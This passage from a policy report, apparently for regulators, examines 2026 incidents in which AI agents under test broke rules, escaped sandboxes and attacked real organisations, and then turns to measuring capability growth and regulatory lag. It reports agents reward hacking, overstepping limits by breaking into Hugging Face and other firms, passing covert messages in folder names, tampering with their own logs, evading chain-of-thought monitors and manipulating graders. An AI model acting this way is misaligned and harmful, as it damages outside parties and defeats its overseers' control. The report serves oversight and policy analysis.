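Agents also break rules in tests when nobody has asked them to. In July 2026 UK AISI published results for five models on hacking exercises with clear rules and an intended solution. All five broke the rules in some runs, at rates from 7.8 to 14.1 per cent, as The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports. Some searched the internet for answers and others attacked systems outside the exercise. The true rates may be higher, because an automated monitor counted the cases and could have missed some. The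 institute found no clear link between rule-breaking and capability and thinks training methods matter a great deal, so developers may be able to bring the rates down. Asking the models afterwards was an unreliable check, because they described their conduct as wrong in fewer than half of the cases.

A more serious problem followed a few days later, between 25 and 28 July, when AI agents the institute was testing took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute was running seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, and the actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (about 3 per cent).

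These percentages are less reliable than they appear because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and material that it had left online. In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

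The design of the test explains part of this behaviour. In some runs the prompt wrongly suggested that the agent could not solve the task within its intended scope, and the agents were not specifically told to leave outsiders alone. According to OpenAI, however, the prompt did list the networks they were allowed to attack and name several systems they were not. In some runs an agent went beyond the exercise even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. UK AISI cannot yet say when the agent reasoned about its targets as real and when it reasoned about them as fictional.

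The episode also tested UK AISI's own safeguards. Staff contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, but it had already run for three days. They learned of it from a general security alert because the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. UK AISI concedes that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, restricted internet access and added live monitoring. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume.

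The institute had nevertheless tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation that allowed supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, Astra completed such an attack without being asked, and against targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Blaze's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.5 had rates near zero, though in fewer runs. Astra still occasionally carried out a full attack when the researchers told it to focus on listed parts of the environment.

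By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra broke security and safety rules less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol did in the company's own alignment evaluations. Both findings can be correct, because a model may break rules less often across a wide range of tasks but more often in one scenario that offers a tempting shortcut. The table shows how much the results depend on the test.

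| Model | Broke the rules of a hacking exercise | Acted against outsiders in the July runs | Completed a simulated supply-chain attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | – | near zero |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 1 of 35 runs | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 9 of 43 runs | – |

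GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are almost equal in the first column but differ widely in the last. A regulator who saw only one of these columns, or only OpenAI's overall assessment, could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which model to worry about.

These figures do not measure the chance that a ChatGPT or Claude customer will set off an attack, because the agents were given hacking tasks and lacked filters that the public products have. OpenAI told Axios that the conditions of the July runs "do not reflect ordinary use" (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). The results are still relevant to what a customer's agent might do if a filter missed something. They are most relevant where people use powerful models with fewer restrictions, especially in the developers' own research systems. UK AISI warns that agents could take unintended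 actions in such settings, and several developers have since reported real intrusions that began there. By December 2026, the institute's view was that developers "cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended" (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

### What has improved, and at what cost

OpenAI also claimed progress on deliberate misuse in the documents it published with GPT-6 Astra. It found the model substantially more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI was assessing its own product, but the finding points in the same direction as UK AISI's earlier measurements and the GAO replay.

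Stronger safeguards had also become more necessary. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. In testing, the model had found several unknown weaknesses in a well-protected operating system and combined them to take full control of it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that safeguards for such a model must stop malicious users and prevent unauthorised action by the model itself, during development as well as before release. A model that resists attack twice as long may not be safer if it can do far more damage once an attack succeeds, so measurements of resistance need to be considered alongside measurements of capability.

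Safeguards create work for the developer. For Astra, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, encrypted saved copies of the model and began monitoring sessions in which it uses tools. Safeguards may also inconvenience users if the model refuses more legitimate requests, so a regulator should ask for the rate of mistaken refusals alongside any claim of better resistance.

Astra is also harder to supervise. Developers monitor current models partly by reading the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what appears there and could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade them. The company saw no sign that Astra hides encoded reasoning in innocent text, and it thinks the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that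 need little reasoning. It has not shown that the stronger safeguards caused this change. Still, the model may break rules less often while the developer becomes less able to notice when it does, and a test that counts only refusals would not detect that second change.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results, OpenAI added a caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also told readers to weigh the results against the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring and the model's ability to recognise a test.

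## Incidents in which developers lost control of their systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A week after the break-in ended, OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the case is better evidence of how well a developer controls its models than any planned attack on a safeguard.

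### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent has to exploit a known vulnerability in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The instructions permitted the agents to use only that vulnerability. OpenAI switched off the filters against hacking requests for its tests, as UK AISI did. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access. The agents could still install software through Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI's network, and many of them used the same credentials to reach it.

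This arrangement had two faults. Artifactory contained undiscovered vulnerabilities, so the sandboxes were less isolated than they seemed. Many of the tasks were also impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of them, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

Two months earlier, on 12 May, an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this at about that time. On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory. A security alert the next day led OpenAI's responders to the run, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.

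The agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the system offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these episodes as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

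On 8 July agents in the new run found another way out through Artifactory and another way to exchange messages, by writing them into folder names. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

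On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the other agents. The next day agents uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal their own credentials when they processed it. Agents then got the servers to run commands. In less than 13 hours they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack, roughly 95 per cent of them running an unreleased research model and the rest GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

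Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to law enforcement and announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

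On 19 July, another alert drew OpenAI's attention to agents that had taken over part of its own research infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored elsewhere. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after its own breach. This connected the two cases. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

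OpenAI recognised its own agents nine days after the break-in began and 55 days after its staff first saw agents reaching the internet. A rule requiring developers to report incidents promptly once they know of them would not have shortened either delay.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI explains the attack as reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended. In its account, the agents went to Hugging Face to look for solutions. METR's staff examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could already produce the right answer to any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that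 the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag.

OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed without breaking into another company. If METR is right about the motive, keeping the solutions off the internet would not have prevented the attack.

The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. Of the 533 agents METR looked at that were already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly took part. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had also tampered with the record of their own actions, though METR found only small trials of the technique. The agents wrote about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break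 things". The absence of malice is little reassurance, because the agents did the damage while pursuing a test score.

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. In one example, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, and the training process rewarded it for the result. When OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had helped to produce the research model, it found that agents had probed systems outside their task more often as the run went on. The company calls the July attack an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. That combination may well be rare, but the habits behind the attack had been growing for months before OpenAI measured them.

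OpenAI also argues that its commercial safeguards would have caught the attack. In preliminary experiments that OpenAI itself ran after the event, the instructions and software from its coding product reduced the models' tendency to break into outside systems to less than 1 per cent of the original level. METR did not investigate the question but thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. As with UK AISI's tests, the intrusion is therefore better evidence about the developer's research systems than about the risk to an ordinary ChatGPT customer.

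METR's investigation is the best outside account of the incident, but its three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled them. It also admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions, although it stands by its conclusions.

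METR's remit did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or the origins of the behaviour in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations, which could take weeks or months, to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies would work.

### Anthropic's breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems at three organisations. The earliest dated from April.

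In all six runs, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. The models' task was to break into a fictional network and find a flag, and nobody had told them where not to look.

In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In each run, the model eventually identified the system as real in its reasoning but continued anyway.

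In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model took and used. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it took the computers' date, 2026, as a sign of staging.

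In the last case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model's behaviour match what its developer intends. OpenAI, by contrast, described its agents' actions as misaligned with their tasks. Anthropic's models did use access that had been left open to them, whereas OpenAI's agents broke through restrictions to get theirs. The false instructions also help explain some of the behaviour, but they cannot fully explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, and later backed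 away from that statement.

Anthropic has since reported more cases, and by late October it counted four models that had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 October, also describes less serious behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting round a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of these cases involved American government websites, and some occurred during employees' use of Claude rather than in tests. Anthropic says the effects were minimal, but outsiders cannot easily check this because it withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request.

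Anthropic counted successful break-ins and found them in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. UK AISI counted any unsanctioned action and found it in 9 of 43 runs of Mythos 5, a rate almost 5,000 times as high. The two rates are not directly comparable because they count different things and because UK AISI's agents had internet access by design. Most of Anthropic's tests were probably never connected to the internet, so its figure may not be a meaningful failure rate.

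The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. Anthropic found its cases only because it reviewed old records, and neither of the two organisations it had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. A developer that never searches or keeps the results to itself will appear to have a better record than Anthropic. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures "do not establish an industry pattern", though it accepts that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

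### Harm in ordinary use

The most serious allegations about chatbots in everyday use concern people at risk of suicide. These cases involve no hacking or disabled filters, but establishing what the chatbot caused is much harder.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. At that stage, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court never decided that question.

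In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. The company's reply does not by itself refute the parents' account, because ChatGPT could have given that advice and still have given harmful answers at other times.

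OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can degrade during long conversations, when a distressed user may come to depend on the chatbot. Two months later it estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week.

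The 1.2 million figure counts users who may need a careful answer and does not measure how many received a bad one. OpenAI also reported that an updated model behaved as intended in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about self-harm, compared with 77 per cent for its predecessor. The remaining 9 per cent cannot be applied to the 1.2 million users, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. To estimate how many users received bad answers, a regulator would need clinicians to review a random sample of real conversations, which only the developer has.

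### What developers admit in writing

Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of the dangers its models pose. In August 2026 it assessed an unreleased model that it called Model 2 and said it was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It was less confident because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models' abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise that they are being tested more often than the company believes. Anthropic still judged the expected harm from known misbehaviour to be low. According to thezvi, METR questioned Anthropic's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

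The company used stronger language on 26 October, when it warned in a filing with the US securities regulator, made before offering shares to the public, that it might deploy models whose behaviour it could not adequately verify. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports Anthropic's disclosure that AI models, including its own, have tried to manipulate the systems that grade or oversee them. Models that Anthropic uses to assess other models have also misbehaved. If a model distorts its own assessment, the company could conclude that the model is safer than it is and release it. Anthropic adds that its monitoring does not cover every use of its models and may miss subtle misbehaviour.

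Companies write such warnings partly to limit their liability. Investors who lose money can sue if a registration statement omitted an important risk, so lawyers have good reason to list every harm they can foresee. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic's list takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. A longer list does not mean a product is more dangerous, and "may deploy" could cover anything from a remote possibility to a likely one.

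The statements about past events deserve more weight. A company can be liable for false statements as well as omissions, and Anthropic gains nothing with investors by inventing incidents in which its models interfered with oversight. The State of AI argues that a warning in a prospectus differs from the same warning in an essay or interview because it is a legal representation to people deciding whether to buy shares.

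Some critics think Anthropic's IPO filing understates the danger. thezvi finds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as a routine problem. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that it contains little about risks to everyone else. The filing is meant to focus on investors, since securities law protects buyers of shares. A regulator concerned with public safety would have to ask for the test results and monitoring records behind the warnings.

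### Pauses

Developers have also stopped work on their own initiative. By 25 July OpenAI had halted all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and of models derived from it, but it did not find and shut down one little-used version from the same family until 29 July. In August it slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking ability. It paused training again in August and September, and in September it shelved a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

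One can fairly read these decisions as developers exercising control, since a company that had completely lost control of its technology could not shut a model down. Delaying a product also costs money and may help a rival, so the pauses are some evidence that the companies take their own test results seriously.

But controlling when a model is released is different from controlling what it does while running. OpenAI could stop its research model once it knew about the attack, but by then the agents had already entered and left Hugging Face's systems. Release decisions are also voluntary, so companies can reverse them. In October thezvi read Anthropic's filing as a refusal to slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. Anthropic paused its releases five weeks later, which is welcome, but regulators could not have predicted the pause from its stated policy.

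A pause in releases would also not cover internal use, where most of these intrusions began. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind the Hugging Face attack, and only a small number of its staff had access to it, so delaying a public launch would not have prevented the attack.

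## How fast models change and how fast rules change

Developers can pause or resume releases at will, faster than legislators can change a law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, about 63 months later. Whether that was too slow depends on how much the models changed in that time.

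### Measuring the pace of models

METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, produces the best-known measure. It has a collection of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it hires skilled professionals and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve of roughly this form:

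P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR calls the 50 per cent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

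The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that it may have doubled every four months in 2024. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives readings of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

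The last of these is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. To locate a model's limit, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and few that Opus 4.6 failed were left. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

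This uncertainty affects the latest estimate much more than the long-run rate. The estimated horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, about 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were 5 hours, the doubling time would be 5.6 months, and if it were 66 hours, 3.5 months. (This calculation ignores the error in GPT-4's estimate.) A regulator can therefore be fairly confident about the general pace on these tasks while knowing little about what the newest model can do.

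METR has since tried to extend its range, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

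Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release. Between February 2024 and June 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 new leaders, which held first place for a median of about seven weeks. It counts a new leader whenever the top score rises, even if the increase is within the margin of error, so some of these changes may not be real.

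Epoch AI reports that the index has risen in roughly a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in text before answering. The straight line is compatible with repeated doubling of task length, because the index's points have no natural unit and the logarithm of task length also rises in a straight line if the length doubles at regular intervals. Progress on both measures has been faster since 2024, when growth on the index rose, by Epoch's estimate, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

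More recently, METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's reservations: the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Either could exaggerate the acceleration.

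The estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released, so an authority that watches only products on the market could miss some of the acceleration. Nor could the authority verify the estimate from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. He also acknowledged that policymakers find it difficult to judge the rate of progress from outside.

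### From proposal to enforcement

Of the AI Act's 63 months, about 39 passed between the proposal and entry into force in August 2024, and another 24 before the AI Office could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Developers' duties under those rules began a year before that. The total slightly overstates how long the EU took to respond to this technology, because the Commission wrote its proposal before ChatGPT existed and legislators added general-purpose models later. Enforcement began 44 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

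California was much faster. A state senator introduced its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires less than the AI Act, mainly that large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The governor had vetoed a more demanding bill in September 2024, and counting from that bill's introduction, California took about 23 months to bring a law into effect.

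If capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) over a rule-making period of *m* months. Over 24 months, it grows by a factor of 64 with a four-month doubling time and about 11 with a seven-month doubling time. The table applies this formula to the rule-making periods of actual laws. It leaves out the four-month doubling time for periods that began before 2024, when there was little sign of that faster rate.

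| Period | Months | Growth in task length, doubling every seven months | Growth in task length, doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's act, introduction to effect | 12 | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| AI Act, entry into force to enforcement | 24 | 11 times | 64 times |
| AI Act, ChatGPT's release to enforcement | 44 | 78 times | – |
| AI Act, proposal to enforcement | 63 | 512 times | – |

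Suppose legislators had started a 24-month process in December 2024 with o1 and its 40-minute horizon in mind. By the time they finished, horizons would have reached seven hours at the slower rate or about 43 hours at the faster rate. Opus 4.6 appeared 14 months into that period. The slower rate predicts a horizon of less than three hours by then, which is below the bottom of METR's interval for that model, so the faster rate fits this period better.

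### Task length and danger

A horizon 64 times as long does not make a model 64 times as dangerous. A longer horizon matters most for hacking, because it brings attacks that would take an expert a full day within the model's reach. It has almost nothing to do with whether a chatbot gives a suicidal teenager a bad answer. Even for hacking, the danger also depends on the safeguards and on who has access to the model.

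METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that they involve no other agents and few penalise mistakes. Someone breaking into a company's network faces defenders who may notice an error, so success on the tasks may overstate what a model could do there. Witkin also criticises METR's sample of human testers as small and biased. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the measure, which seems too strong given that Epoch's broader index also shows an acceleration. But most of Epoch's benchmarks also consist of questions with checkable answers, so the two measures may share a bias.

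Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which is much shorter but has grown at a similar rate. It doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because that would require many more tasks, and very short ones. If a model's 80 per cent horizon is a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon, the curve implies that a model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks shorter than five minutes. This extends the curve well beyond what METR can check, but it supports Marcus's point about reliability. An employer handing work to an agent needs something close to 99 per cent reliability. An attacker who can try again after a failure may be satisfied with 50 per cent or less, so the low bar is less of a problem for judging misuse.

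The most serious challenge to the doubling times is Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle far shorter tasks in actual research than benchmarks suggest. He also argues that the length of task OpenAI's models complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Four months is a short period, and he had little Anthropic data. Still, a regulator should not treat the factor of 64 as a measure of practical usefulness. If useful capability doubled only once a year, it would grow fourfold over 24 months and about 38-fold over 63, so legislators would still be working from old evidence.

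### The pacing problem

Scholars of technology regulation call this mismatch between technical and legal change the pacing problem. In a 2011 book, the American legal scholar Gary Marchant identified two sources of it. Many laws assume that technology will stay roughly as it was when legislators wrote them, and legislatures, agencies and courts have themselves become slower to adapt. Better drafting helps with the first problem, but only changes to the institutions help with the second.

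The evidence dilemma that governments face with AI resembles a problem David Collingridge described in 1980. By the time a technology's harms are clear, changing course has become expensive. Faster progress shortens the time in which a government can both understand a system and still redirect it. Even experts who only had to describe AI for governments struggled to keep up. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in October 2025 that they had started publishing interim updates because one report a year was not enough.

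People in government have described both how fast AI changes and how slowly governments respond. For a New York Times inquiry in September 2026, which The Indian Express carried at greater length, Satariano and Kang interviewed more than 20 lawmakers, technologists and policy experts. Their article, *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, concluded that AI had made the gap between policy and technology one of the widest ever. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said that when Parliament adopted the AI Act, "we couldn't even conceive of what AI is now able to do." Darren Jones, a British MP who worked on technology policy in government, blamed the institutions: "Governments consider things in time scales of years, not weeks or months."

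This testimony is useful for understanding how the problem looks to those who have to deal with it, but it is weak evidence that the gap is historically wide. The reporters do not compare AI with earlier technologies by any common measure, and the people most worried about slow regulation may have been the most willing to talk. Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the AI Act who resigned from the Commission in 2024, said the aim had been to pass the law and think about implementation later, so part of the delay may come from how the EU planned its work rather than from the pace of AI.

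### How far a slow law can keep up

A law can require developers to assess and reduce serious risks and leave the methods to a code that officials and experts revise more often, so the law itself does not have to describe the latest model. Supporters of the AI Act say it was designed to evolve in this way. The code of practice for general-purpose models took about nine months to draft, from autumn 2024 to July 2025, much less time than the Act itself. A duty to prevent serious harm does not go out of date when the length of tasks a model can complete doubles.

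Someone still has to decide whether a developer has met that duty, and the tests for this can go out of date quickly. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's horizon, skips some releases for lack of capacity, and ran out of sufficiently hard tasks in 2026. An authority that took two months to evaluate the leading model would often publish its findings after another model had overtaken it, though the findings would still be useful because people keep using older models. Broadly worded laws therefore shift work from legislators to the regulator's technical staff.

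Slow adoption could give governments more time. Bengio and colleagues note that people need time to fit AI systems into their work, and many harms grow with use rather than capability. This argument is convincing for AI in hospitals or banks, which usually buy, test and approve a system before relying on it. It is less convincing for consumer chatbots, since ChatGPT reached about 800 million weekly users within three years of its release. It hardly applies to deliberate misuse, which needs only one capable user, or to break-ins by agents that a developer is still testing.

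Some of the delay is also a political choice. The AI Act delays enforcement against developers of general-purpose models until 24 months after the law entered into force, partly to give companies and authorities time to prepare, and the EU has since postponed other parts of it. In Washington, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, quickly drafted a bill to require safety testing after Anthropic warned in April 2026 about the hacking ability of its Mythos model. Five months later, no vote was in sight. According to Satariano and Kang, some members wanted to wait for the midterm elections, others were reluctant to restrain an industry that President Trump wanted to keep free of regulation, and companies lobbied intensely.

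Governments can also act quickly when they already have the power to, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. Slow institutions are therefore only part of the reason rules lag behind models. Better procedures and more technical staff could make a rule faster to write and apply, but they would not have given Trahan and Obernolte the votes to pass one.

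## What the law demands of developers and lets authorities do

Few laws require a developer to stop its system producing a particular output. One that does is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

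An app sold for undressing people in photographs breaks the ban because that is its purpose. Under the new Article 5(1a), the developer of a general-purpose image tool breaks the ban only if two conditions are met. Such output must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the tool must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it and to correct misuse that people observe or report. The Irish law firm William Fry explains in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) that the mere ability to make such images is not enough.

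### How an authority would apply the test

If users complain that a popular image generator will undress people in photographs, the authority first has to check whether the images fall within the ban. The ban excludes cartoons, physically impossible bodies and edits that expose nothing new. The authority then has to find out whether other people can get the same result.

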